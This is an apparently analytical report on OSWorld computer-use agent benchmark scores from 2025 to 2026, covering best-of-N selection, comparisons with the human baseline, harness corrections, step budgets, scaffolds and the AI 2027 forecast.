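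There is also a reasonable case for accepting the 72.6% score. The judge had no access to the answers, so the system as a whole did deliver a correct result on that share of the tasks. A person who asks for a finished document cares whether it is right, and may not mind how many copies of an agent worked on it. Unlike a single office worker, a computer can attempt the same job ten times at once and discard nine of the results.

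However, the score only weakly supports Simular's description of the milestone as "human-like reliability", because picking the best of several attempts doesn't make the individual runs more consistent. Agent S3 with GPT-5 completed only about 128 of OSWorld's 361 tasks, or 35%, in all ten runs.

The extra attempts also raised the cost per task. A single GPT-5 run averaged $0.72, so ten cost $7.20. The narratives and the judge's decision bring the total to between $7.30 and $8.40, depending on whether Simular's figure of $0.11 for narratives covers one run or all ten. Across the whole suite, that is roughly $2,400 to $2,800 more than running each task once. About 26 more tasks were completed, at a cost of around $90 to $105 each.

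The ten runs can be done in parallel, so the wait is much shorter than ten times 891 seconds. Even so, the full test took 17 and a half hours on four large host machines, each able to support about 40 virtual machines. Writing the narratives and choosing between them took about an hour and 40 minutes of that time. The ten runs used about two and a half hours of computer time per task, compared with the students' median time of under two minutes.

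Best-of-N also requires every run to start from the same state. This is easy with virtual machines such as OSWorld's. On someone's own desktop, simultaneous runs could interfere, for example by editing the same file. If they ran one after another, each would have to undo the previous run's changes first. Once the judge has chosen a run, the user also needs its files and settings.

Separate machines don't solve the problem when a task changes something outside them. If ten runs each send an email, choosing the best run afterwards doesn't recall the other nine emails. Runs that share an online shopping cart or a cloud folder can also disturb each other's work. Simular's researchers acknowledge these limits. An agent could prepare ten drafts and send only the chosen one, but it would have to recognise beforehand which action can't be undone. OSWorld tests little of this, because most of its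 tasks change files and settings on a machine that the harness can reset.

### The earlier claim by AGI, Inc.

A little-known company, AGI, Inc., claimed a score above the human figure before Simular did. Its agent appeared on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard as AGI-0 around 21 October 2025, with a success rate of 76.3%. *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025), the company's announcement, calls the system OSAgent and gives its score as 274.52 out of 360, or 76.26%. The best result from a major developer's own model at that time was about 61%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

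AGI, Inc. did not publish a step budget or the number of attempts per task. It describes a single model that operates the computer with clicks and keystrokes, checks the result of each action and corrects mistakes on the next turn. Like Simular's method, this approach assumes that checking work is easier than doing it, but the model checks its work during the run. The total of 360 tasks is unusual because the maintainers accept results on either 361 or 369.

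A bigger concern is that the model may have trained on the test tasks. The company used reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of tasks, which it describes as "synthetic and OSWorld tasks", along with its own browser environments. Programs like OSWorld's checkers decided whether each practice run had succeeded, and the model learned from the result. OSWorld has only 369 tasks, so most of the practice material must have come from elsewhere. But if the model practised on the test tasks and learned from the same checks used to score it, its score would be weak evidence of how well it handles new tasks.

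The entry later disappeared from the verified leaderboard, although the company kept its claim and let people download the results. Yutori's August 2026 copy of the leaderboard omits it, and in October 2026 Steel still listed the 76.26% as self-reported. The company's own account is therefore the main evidence for the score, though the removal doesn't prove the score wrong. Among results still on the verified list, Simular's 72.6% is the earliest above the human figure.

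## 2026: single attempts pass the human figure

In December 2025, Simular needed ten attempts per task, and a model to choose among them, to match the 72.36% reported for people on OSWorld. In 2026, models passed that figure with one attempt per task, at first by a fraction of a point. By August, the best single model completed 86% of the tasks.

By developers' own figures, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was apparently the first to pass the human figure in a single attempt, leaving aside the claim by AGI, Inc., which never stated its number of attempts. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, dates the model's release to 5 February 2026. Anthropic gives its score as 72.7%, about one task above the human figure. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, Anthropic at first called the suite "OSWorld". A day after the release, it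 changed every mention to "OSWorld-Verified", which is the repaired version, whereas the human figure comes from the original.

### Developers' figures and the maintainers' list

The table keeps developers' own figures apart from the results on XLANG Lab's verified list.

Most of the developers' figures come from Anthropic's system cards, which also include scores published by OpenAI and Google. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes from Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a collection of benchmark results, and the first figure for Claude Opus 4.7 comes from AlgeriaTech's *A Release Aimed at Agents, Not Chat*. The last column uses Yutori's copy of the verified list, which ends on 7 August 2026. A dash marks a figure missing from these sources.

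| Model | Developer's figure | Maintainers' list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% (February) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 72.1% (8 March) |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% (March) | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 79.6% (April), 85.4% (June) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% (April), 82.8% (May) | – |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | – | 73.1% (20 April) |
| Holo3-35B-A3B (H Company) | – | 80.4% (20 April) |
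| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.4% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% (May) | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% (June) | 86.0% (1 August) |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | – | 80.7% (9 July) |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 83.4% (1 August) |

The two kinds of score agree closely for the two models that have both. The maintainers' score is 0.4 points lower for Sonnet 4.6 and one point higher for Fable 5, and an agent's score can easily vary that much between runs. But Sonnet 4.6's two scores fall on either side of the human figure, so whether it passed that figure depends on about two tasks.

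The first single-attempt score above the human figure on the verified list came from a scaffold, Lenovo's HIPPO Agent, which reached 74.5% on 25 February using the older Claude Opus 4.5 and a coding tool. Kimi K2.6 and Holo3 were the first models on the list to pass the human figure without a scaffold or coding tool, both on 20 April. Two more models from Chinese companies, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus (73.3%) and MiniMax M3 (75.2%), had also passed it by early June.

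Holo3's 80.4% is surprising for a model of its size. By the usual naming convention, "35B-A3B" means it has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them at a time. It is listed as a specialised model, which Xie and colleagues define as one trained specifically to operate computers. It scored 7.3 points higher than Kimi K2.6, a general model, and only 0.3 points lower than Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did in July. The score is an average of two runs with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the individual runs were probably between 78% and 83%. A model evidently doesn't have to be large or general to score well on OSWorld. It is less certain how well Holo3 would do on very different software, because its specialised training may have included a lot of practice on tasks like OSWorld's.

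GPT-5.4 got more attention as a milestone, and FoxxeLabs' *GPT-5.4 Becomes First AI to Surpass Human Computer Control Performance* described its 75.0% score as historic. But Opus 4.6 had passed the human figure a month earlier, according to its developer, and HIPPO Agent had already done so on the verified list. GPT-5.4 beat the human figure by a larger margin than either, but only by about ten tasks.

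Outside researchers have got lower scores from some of the same models. At Microsoft Research, GPT-5.4 scored 65.6% on OSWorld, even when it could use code and the accessibility tree as well as screenshots. StateAct reports 77.3% for a screenshot agent with Claude Opus 4.8, six points below Anthropic's figure. Some set-ups do much worse. Wizwand lists Gemini 3 Pro at 20.7%, whereas Simular reached 67.7% by choosing among four runs with Gemini 3. A developer's figure is therefore best read as what the model can do in a harness that suits it. Anthropic also runs its models at maximum effort, the setting at which they reason longest.

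Since August, developers have started to report computer-use scores on OSWorld 2.0, the harder successor to OSWorld. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which it announced in September. Vellum, a software company, also uses OSWorld 2.0 to compare Anthropic's Fable 5.1 with other models. Astra's score is almost the same as the human figure for the original OSWorld, but the two come from different tasks.

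### How Mythos Preview gained 21 tasks without a new model

In April 2026, Anthropic reported 79.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported 85.4% for Mythos Preview. Both scores are averages over five runs, with the same screen resolution, a limit of 100 steps and one attempt per task. Anthropic attributes the difference to two changes in its harness.

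The first change fixed a fault in the zoom tool, which lets a model look more closely at part of the screen. The fault appeared when the model combined the tool with batched actions (several actions sent in one turn), but Anthropic doesn't describe it further. The second change raised the limit on what the model could write in one turn from 16,000 tokens to 128,000. Claude's reasoning counts towards this limit, so under the old limit it could run out of tokens before sending an action if it reasoned at length.

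Chance can't plausibly explain the gain. If Mythos Preview's scores varied between runs about as much as Agent S3's did with GPT-5 (a standard deviation of 1.5 points), the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about one point. The actual difference was 5.8 points, or about 21 tasks, which reduced failures by more than a quarter.

The same correction raised Claude Opus 4.7's score by 4.8 points, or about 17 tasks. AlgeriaTech reported 78.0% after the model's release in April, and Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 listed Opus 4.7 at 82.8% in May. Anthropic concluded that it had been "underreporting OSWorld performance across our model families".

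Anthropic made both changes at once, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Mythos Preview accepts images up to 1,568 pixels on the longer side, so a 1,920-pixel-wide screenshot has to be shrunk, and a working zoom tool could recover the lost detail. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the test of finding small targets in large screenshots, Anthropic found that tools for cropping and analysing images raised Mythos Preview's score from 79.3% to 93.0%. Opus 4.7 accepts images up to 2,576 pixels wide, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model, so it could process an OSWorld screenshot at full size. It still gained almost as much from the two changes as Mythos Preview did, which suggests that the token limit mattered too.

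The correction also changes what one can say about progress between models. Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% in February and Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, a rise of 10.7 points in less than four months. It has three parts:

| Step | Scores | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, old harness | 72.7% to 78.0% | +5.3 |
| Opus 4.7, old harness to new | 78.0% to 82.8% | +4.8 |
| Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, new harness | 82.8% to 83.4% | +0.6 |

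Almost half of the apparent rise came from the harness. The two new models together added 5.9 points, nearly all of it with Opus 4.7.

The correction also changed rankings between companies. Opus 4.7 went from 0.7 points behind GPT-5.5 to 4.1 points ahead. Anthropic compared its own remeasured scores with the figures OpenAI and Google had published for their models. Those companies' harnesses may also have faults, which Anthropic had no particular reason to look for.

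There is a good case for such corrections, because a broken zoom tool is not a model weakness and won't affect people using the model in a working product. OSWorld normally limits the number of steps, and Anthropic left that limit at 100. But the larger token allowance also lets a model use more computing power on each step, so it does more than repair a fault. Developers are also more likely to investigate a score that seems too low than one that seems too high. The maintainers' 86.0% for Fable 5, slightly above Anthropic's own figure, suggests that the new set-up doesn't inflate scores, though this evidence is weaker if the maintainers used agent code supplied by Anthropic.

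### How large a lead has to be

The human figure and the agents' scores both come from a few hundred tasks. If those tasks are a sample of the things people do on a computer, another sample would have given somewhat different results. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / N)

Here p is the success rate and N the number of tasks. For the students, with 72.36% on 369 tasks, this gives 2.3 points. An agent with a score near 72% on 361 tasks has a standard error of about 2.4 points. A comparison has to allow for the uncertainty in both scores:

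standard error of the lead = √(2.3² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.3 points

By a common rule of thumb, a lead is clearly more than chance when it is at least about twice its standard error. The table applies this rule to single-attempt scores from 2026.

| Model | Score | Lead over people in points | In tasks | Lead divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, developer's figure | 72.5% | 0.1 | about 1 | 0.0 |
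| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 0.7 | 3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 2.6 | 10 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 6.3 | 23 | 2.0 |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | 8.0 | 29 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 11.0 | 40 | 3.6 |
| Claude Fable 5, maintainers' figure | 86.0% | 13.6 | 49 | 4.6 |

The first models to pass the human figure thus performed about as well as people, as far as this suite can measure. GPT-5.4 led by ten tasks, but could easily have trailed on a different set of tasks. GPT-5.5, at about 79%, is borderline, and scores above 80% are too high for sampling error to explain.

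This calculation is a little too cautious because it treats the students and the agents as if they had worked on separate samples, when they did nearly the same tasks. If the tasks that were hard for people also tended to be hard for agents, the uncertainty in the lead is smaller than calculated. A task-by-task comparison would show how much smaller.

Anthropic averages over five runs, which reduces the effect of luck in individual runs. But all five use the same tasks, so the result still depends on which tasks the suite contains. The students' results depend on the choice of tasks too, and also on luck in individual attempts, since each task apparently had one human attempt and another student might have passed where the first failed.

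The comparison with people is also slightly uncertain because most agents skip the eight tasks that need a Google Drive account. The students attempted all 369 tasks and passed 267. Their score on the other 361 was therefore between 71.7% (259 passes), if they passed all eight Google Drive tasks, and 74.0% (267 passes), if they failed all eight. The scores of Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 all fall within that range.

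### A human figure from before the repairs

A larger problem than sampling error is that the students worked on the original suite in 2024, while the 2026 agents worked on the repaired one. The repairs mostly made checkers accept more correct work, and some agents scored up to eight points higher afterwards. Students whose correct work the old checkers rejected would have gained too. In mid-2026, Xie and colleagues' project page still listed the human figure as 72.36%.

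The published total isn't enough to calculate the students' score on the repaired suite, but we can test how much the conclusion depends on that score. If the repairs had helped people as much as they helped the agents that gained most, about eight points, the human figure would be around 80%. GPT-5.5 would be slightly below people and Holo3 level with them. Opus 4.8 would lead by three points, which is within sampling error. Only Fable 5 would still be more or less clearly ahead, by 5.6 points, which is about twice the standard error.

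Eight points may be too much, because several agents gained almost nothing from the repairs and some of the students' failures were surely their own mistakes. The students failed roughly 100 of the 361 tasks and would have needed about 49 more passes to match Fable 5's 86%. To close that gap, faults that the maintainers have since repaired would have to account for about half of those failures. That seems unlikely, so Fable 5 probably outperforms those students on these tasks.

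Those students, however, were new to the applications. The graduate students who later worked from prepared solutions passed all 369 tasks. A fair figure for experienced users would probably be somewhere between the two results. The claim that agents are better than people at this work depends heavily on whether that figure is above or below 86%, and the 2024 result doesn't show which.

A success rate also leaves out speed. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that GPT-6 Astra could handle spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed". An OSWorld score can't test that claim, because a task counts the same whether it takes one minute or twenty. For OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI uses simulations of response time to estimate that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task and its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about 75. These estimates show an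 improvement between models, but they can't support Brockman's comparison without human times for the same tasks.

### Little room left at the top

Anthropic's scores barely changed from May 2026. Mythos Preview scored 85.4% on the corrected harness, Mythos 5 scored 85.0%, and Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both scored 83.4%. Even including the maintainers' 86.0% for Fable 5, the highest and lowest scores differ by about nine tasks.

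Mythos 5 scored 0.4 points lower than Mythos Preview on OSWorld-Verified, a difference of between one and two tasks, even though it did better on many other tests. Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had trained. It scored 80.3% against the older model's 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and 55.0% against 43.0% on RiemannBench, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It was also better at finding targets on the screen without extra tools, scoring 87.3% against 79.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

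Faulty tasks probably explain part of this. Epoch AI judged that about 36 tasks in the repaired suite still had serious errors. Fable 5 scored 86.0%, which means it failed about 50 tasks, and most of those could be faulty. But the score doesn't show which tasks it failed.

Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a scaffold with a coding tool, has the highest score on Yutori's list. It reached 90.2% in July with one attempt per task, which shows that 86% is not a strict ceiling. It failed about 35 tasks, almost exactly as many as Epoch considered seriously faulty. A capable agent may still pass some of the faulty tasks, for example by guessing what an unclear instruction means. Further gains at this level may depend as much on guessing what the checkers accept as on using software well.

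Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, so the safeguards that distinguish them made no difference to the score. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 routes some requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a suite of command-line tasks, this happened in 20.9% of runs, and Fable 5 scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5.

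### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, forecast that agents would score 65% on OSWorld by August 2025. It also forecast that leading developers would have models scoring 80% internally by December 2025, and that the public would have access to such models by April 2026. When the scenario was published, OpenAI had reported a score of 38.1% for its Computer-Using Agent.

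The August forecast was too optimistic. The best score on the verified list that month was CoAct-1's 60.8%, and CoAct-1 combined several models and a coding tool. The best single model on the list, the specialised AutoGLM-OS-9B, had 47.3% with a coding tool and the accessibility tree. The best without either, Claude Sonnet 4, had 43.9%. How late the 65% arrived depends on what counts:

- Agent S3 passed it in October 2025, at 69.9%, by choosing among ten attempts.
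- With one attempt per task, Agent S3 passed it in December, at 66.0% with Claude Opus 4.5.
- A single model without a scaffold first passed it on the verified list in March 2026, when Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1%. Wizwand gives Opus 4.5 a slightly earlier 66.3%.

The delay was therefore about two months on the loosest reading and seven on the strictest.

By April 2026, agents had caught up with the forecast. Holo3 reached 80.4% on the verified list on 20 April, but it was a small specialised model, and the scenario had imagined a leading company's general agent. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic made generally available on 16 April, is a closer match. Its score at the time was 78.0%, narrowly short of the forecast, but by the end of May the harness correction had raised it to 82.8%, enough to meet it.

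The December forecast is harder to judge because it concerned models that outsiders couldn't test. On the verified list, the best single-attempt score at the end of 2025 was 67.1%. Mythos Preview is the clearest example of a strong model kept from the public. It scored 79.6% at first and 85.4% after the correction, but Anthropic announced it in April, so its score doesn't show what the company had in December.

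The comparison makes the forecast's 65% look more accurate than it was, because the scenario predates the July 2025 repairs and so referred to the original suite. The best scores on that version in the summer of 2025 were below 50%, much further from 65% than CoAct-1's result on the repaired one. The forecast still got the pace roughly right. It implied a rise of 15 points between August 2025 and April 2026, and the best single-attempt score on the verified list rose by almost 20, from 60.8% to 80.4%.

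## What matched comparisons say about the sources of the rise

Better models are only one possible cause of the rise from 12% to 86% on OSWorld, because step budgets, scaffolds and the test itself also changed. Comparing runs that differ in only one respect can separate these causes. XLANG Lab's list of verified results suits this well, because every run uses the OSWorld-Verified tasks and checkers, and the list gives each run's model, step budget and scaffold. The comparisons suggest that newer models account for more than half of the rise. Scaffolds made a large difference in 2025 and a much smaller one in 2026.

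Most of the scores used here come from Yutori's copy of the list, which matches the figures XLANG Lab gave for the same runs in its 2025 post. Most are also from single runs, so a gap of less than about four points between two agents could be chance. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that scores varied even with the model's random choices turned off, because of delays, network problems and small differences in how the screen looked. The code around a model can matter more. EvoCUA-8B scores 46.1% on the list with a 50-step limit, but *ComputerSD* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured 41.3% with the same limit, averaged over three runs.

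### Newer models in the same set-up

The table follows three companies' models over time. It includes only runs with 100 steps in which the agent worked from screenshots, without a scaffold or coding tool.

| Company | Model | Date on the list | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 | 35.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | 41.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 62.9% |
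| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | 72.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 86.0% |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | July 2025 | 5.0% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-VL-Flash | October 2025 | 41.6% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.7 Plus | May 2026 | 73.3% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi-VL-A3B | July 2025 | 10.3% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 63.3% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 73.1% |

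Anthropic's models gained 50 points, Moonshot AI's 63 and Alibaba's 68. Luck in single runs can't explain gains of this size at three companies. The largest gain between consecutive Claude models, from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, was 21.5 points, or about 78 tasks.

Some of the newer models are also much bigger or more expensive than the ones they follow. Fable 5, for example, costs more than three times as much per token as Sonnet 4.6, according to Steel. Part of the gain from Sonnet 4.6 to Fable 5 probably also comes from a better harness. On Anthropic's corrected harness, Steel lists Sonnet 4.6 at 78.5%, six points above its earlier score, and Fable 5 at 85.0%. This narrows the gap between them from 13.9 points to 6.5.

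Anthropic's chart of its Sonnet models is less useful here because it shows scores on the original suite for models before Sonnet 4.5 and on the repaired suite from Sonnet 4.5 on. Part of the rise in the chart may therefore come from the repairs.

A second way to isolate the model is to replace it inside a scaffold.

| Scaffold | Steps | Older model | Newer model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
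| Jedi-7B | 100 | GPT-4o, 29.3% | o3, 51.0% | +21.7 |
| GTA1 | 100 | o3, 53.1% | GPT-5, 63.4% | +10.3 |
| UiPath Screen Agent | 50 | GPT-5, 53.6% | Claude Opus 4.5, 64.4% | +10.8 |
| Agent S3, one run per task | 100 | GPT-5, 62.6% | Claude Opus 4.5, 66.0% | +3.4 |
| Pointer Agent | 100 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 81.5% | Claude Opus 4.7, 83.6% | +2.1 |

About two of GTA1's 10.3 points came from a larger grounding model rather than from GPT-5.

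How much a model adds to the score depends on the rest of the agent. Replacing GPT-5 with Opus 4.5 added almost 11 points in UiPath's agent but only 3.4 in Agent S3. UiPath's two runs were three months apart, so the company may have improved its scaffold between them. Agent S3 has a coding agent, which could make up for some of GPT-5's weaknesses in using the screen.

### Longer step budgets

The agent that scored 12% in 2024 could take up to 15 steps per task, while the model that scored 86% in 2026 could take up to 100. The next table shows how scores changed with the step limit for agents that were tested at all three limits.

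| Agent | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with Jedi-7B | 26.8% | 27.0% | 29.3% |
| o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| o3 with Jedi-7B | 42.4% | 50.6% | 51.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 24.3% | 28.2% | 26.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| CoAct-1 | 39.8% | 56.4% | 59.9% |

For o3, the Claude models and CoAct-1, going from 15 steps to 50 added between 8 and 17 points. Going from 50 to 100 added at most 6 points. CoAct-1 gained less than one more point when it went from 100 steps to 150.

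A longer budget can only help in runs that would otherwise have hit the limit:

gain = share of runs cut off at the old limit × share of those runs that the extra steps turn into successes

Both shares tend to be small above 50 steps. A person needs more than 50 actions for only about 5% of OSWorld's tasks, so an agent that is still working after 50 steps has usually made a mistake or got stuck. If it keeps repeating an action that has no effect, another 50 steps won't help.

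Stronger models seem to gain more from extra steps, probably because they more often notice a mistake and try something else. Between 15 and 100 steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 8.5 points, Sonnet 4 about 10 and Sonnet 4.5 20. The pattern also holds when only the planner changes. With Jedi-7B locating where to click, GPT-4o gained 2.5 points and o3 gained 8.6. The exception is o3 on its own, which had a low score but was still improving at 100 steps, perhaps because it needed several attempts to click many of its targets.

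Training can also limit how much a model benefits from longer runs. Xue, Peng and colleagues found that their 32-billion-parameter model gained 16 points between 15 and 50 steps and improved more slowly after that. They attribute the slower improvement mainly to a lack of runs longer than 50 steps in the model's training data.

Extra steps may even lower scores. Sonnet 4's drop from 43.9% to 41.4% could easily be chance, but OpenCUA-7B's drop from 28.2% to 26.6% is less likely to be, since each figure averages three runs with very similar results. An agent that doesn't stop when the task is done can undo a correct result.

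Scoring rules can hide part of the benefit of longer runs. In *ARPO*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report that when an agent ran out of steps, some earlier test code replaced its last action with a declaration that the task was impossible. The agent could then pass OSWorld's deliberately impossible tasks just by reaching the step limit. Without this replacement, the score of UI-TARS-1.5-7B with 15 steps fell from 23.5% to 18.2%. The rule raises scores most when the step limit is low, because more runs reach it.

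A low step limit doesn't always mean a low score. In November 2025, GBOX Agent reached 64.2% with 15 steps, more than Sonnet 4.5 scored with 100. The amount of work in one step can vary between scaffolds, so equal step counts don't guarantee equal work.

### The same model with and without a scaffold

In 2025, a scaffold could more than double a model's score. The last column of the table below gives the share of the model's failures that disappeared when the scaffold was added, because a model at 80% has less room to improve than one at 20%. VLAA-GUI comes from a university laboratory in Santa Cruz and OpenAPA from the company Laiye.

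| Model | Score alone | Score in a scaffold | Gain in points | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 23.0% | Agent S2.5, 56.0% | 33.0 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | UiPath Screen Agent, 67.1% | 0.8 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | VLAA-GUI, 76.3% | 10.0 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maintainers' run | 72.1% | Pointer Agent, 81.5% | 9.4 | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, corrected harness | 78.5% | Pointer Agent, 81.5% | 3.0 | 14% |
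| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | OpenAPA, 78.3% | 2.1 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, corrected harness | 82.8% | Pointer Agent, 83.6% | 0.8 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.3% | StateAct, 78.4% | 1.1 | 5% |

Scaffolds clearly added fewer points as models improved. They also removed a smaller share of failures, but the size of that decline depends on which baseline score is used. Pointer's agent appears to remove a third of Sonnet 4.6's failures compared with the maintainers' run, but only a seventh compared with Anthropic's corrected harness. Much of the scaffold's gain may therefore have come from a better set-up rather than better planning.

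Even a model "alone" needs some code around it. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) notes that anyone who uses OSWorld-Verified must first choose a harness. It starts from Moonshot AI's harness for Kimi and adds a terminal and a file editor, which it describes as a lightweight modification. On the maintainers' list, a coding tool is one feature that distinguishes many scaffolds from plain models.

The most likely reason the gains are shrinking is that newer models can already do what scaffolds did for older ones. For example, Agent S2.5 gave o3 help with clicking that Sonnet 4.6 doesn't need. Weaker models still benefit from scaffolds. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) raised the OSWorld score of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, from 18.3% to 27.2% by giving it a compact visual memory of earlier screens.

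Scaffolds also still help strong models on other suites. Yang and colleagues tested StateAct with Claude Opus 4.8 on four of the shorter suites and reported partial scores:

| Suite | Opus 4.8 alone | With StateAct | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 80.9% | 81.9% | 1.0 |
| Windows Agent Arena | 41.6% | 50.6% | 9.0 |
| AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 69.0% | 81.9% | 12.9 |
| MobileWorld (phone tasks) | 51.3% | 70.1% | 18.8 |

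The same scaffold was almost useless on OSWorld-Verified, where few solvable tasks remain, but valuable everywhere else. Strong models therefore still benefit from scaffolds in general.

Scaffolds mainly helped agents reach high scores sooner. By the dates on the list, a single model without a scaffold or coding tool passed CoAct-1's 60.8% in under three months, HIPPO Agent's 74.5% in under two months, and the 83.6% of Pointer's agent in about ten weeks. It took five months for one to pass GTA1's 63.4%.

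### From 12% to 86%

GPT-4 scored 12.2% on the original suite in 2024, working from the accessibility tree with 15 steps. Fable 5 scored 86.0% on the repaired suite, working from screenshots with 100 steps. The difference is 73.8 points.

Neither agent used a separate grounding model, a special coding tool or best-of-N, so these can't directly explain the difference between the two. They do help explain the records set in between. In August 2025, for instance, CoAct-1 scored 59.9% with 100 steps, while o3, the model that directed it, scored 23.0% alone. Scaffolding, grounding and code would account for a very large share of the rise as of that month. By August 2026, one model did both the planning and the clicking.

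The table gives rough limits for each change between the 2024 and 2026 agents. These limits are based on other agents' results, because nobody has tested Fable 5 under 2024 conditions.

| Change | Points | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired tasks and checkers | 0 to 8 | The same agents on both versions |
| 100 steps instead of 15 | 2.5 to 20 | GPT-4o with Jedi-7B at the low end, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the high end |
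| Corrected harness | 0 to 6 | Anthropic's repeated tests of its own models |
| Screenshots instead of the accessibility tree | −7 to 0 | GPT-4's scores with each input in 2024 |
| Newer models | 40 to 78 | What remains of the 73.8 points |

Subtracting the highest values for every other change from the whole rise gives a lower limit for newer models of 73.8 − 8 − 20 − 6 = 39.8 points. Subtracting the lowest values gives an upper limit of 73.8 − 2.5 + 7 = 78.3 points. The upper limit exceeds the whole rise because the 2024 agent had help that Fable 5 did not. With only screenshots, GPT-4 with vision scored about 5%, so newer models had to make up the seven points that the help had added.

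Even the lower limit for the contribution of newer models is more than half of the rise. The matched Claude runs support this, since they show a 50-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5, or about 44 points if the harness correction accounts for six of those points. The limits could be wrong. For example, Fable 5 might lose more than 20 points with a 15-step budget, which would reduce the lower limit.

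### Why the parts don't add up

The ranges are wide mainly because the changes affect each other. Four runs with the same grounding model, Jedi-7B, show this on a small scale.

| Planner | 15 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 29.3% |
| o3 | 42.4% | 51.0% |

Replacing GPT-4o with o3 and raising the budget to 100 steps together add 24.2 points. Raising the budget first adds 2.5 points, and changing the model then adds 21.7. Changing the model first adds 15.6 points, and raising the budget then adds 8.6. Both calculations are correct, so the contribution of each change depends on the order. Averaging the two assigns 18.7 points to the model and 5.6 to the extra steps, but this split is a convention rather than a measurement.

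This happens because a task usually requires several things to go right. Suppose an agent chooses the right plan on 40% of tasks and carries out a plan correctly 40% of the time. If the two are independent, it succeeds on 16% of tasks. Raising either rate to 90% lifts success to 36%, a gain of 20 points. Raising both lifts it to 81%, a gain of 65 points, which is 25 more than the two separate gains combined. Those 25 points depend on both improvements, so they can't be attributed to planning or execution alone.

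Comparing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 gives a similar result. The newer model led by 11.7 points when both were allowed 15 steps, 14.2 with 50 and 21.5 with 100. Part of its lead comes from making better use of long runs, which shows only when an agent is allowed enough steps.

The effects of a scaffold's parts are even harder to separate, because developers usually add several at once. GTA1, for example, gave o3 a grounding model, extra actions and a judge, but the list records one score for the combination. Developers sometimes remove one part at a time to measure its effect, but those results apply to their own system. Yang and colleagues did this for StateAct on OSWorld 2.0, where the full system had a partial score of 61.6%. The score fell by 10.3 points when the main agent operated the screen itself, 4.1 without the final check, and 2.9 without both the plan and the summaries of earlier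 work. These losses total 17.3 points, although the whole scaffold scored only 6.8 points higher than the ordinary screenshot agent.

### Practice on tasks like those in the test

"Newer models" covers larger model size, better general training, and practice on computer tasks that may closely resemble OSWorld's. The leading companies publish little about the tasks they train on, so the best evidence comes from open models.

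*EvoCUA* shows how much practice on similar tasks can add. Xue, Peng and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese company Meituan, had a model write tens of thousands of new tasks for common desktop programs in the same format as OSWorld's, with a checker program for each task. The model ran every checker in a virtual machine and revised it until it worked. To keep test material out, the team removed instructions that meant the same as OSWorld's, checkers or answers that overlapped with OSWorld's, and, in some areas, tasks that started from identical settings.

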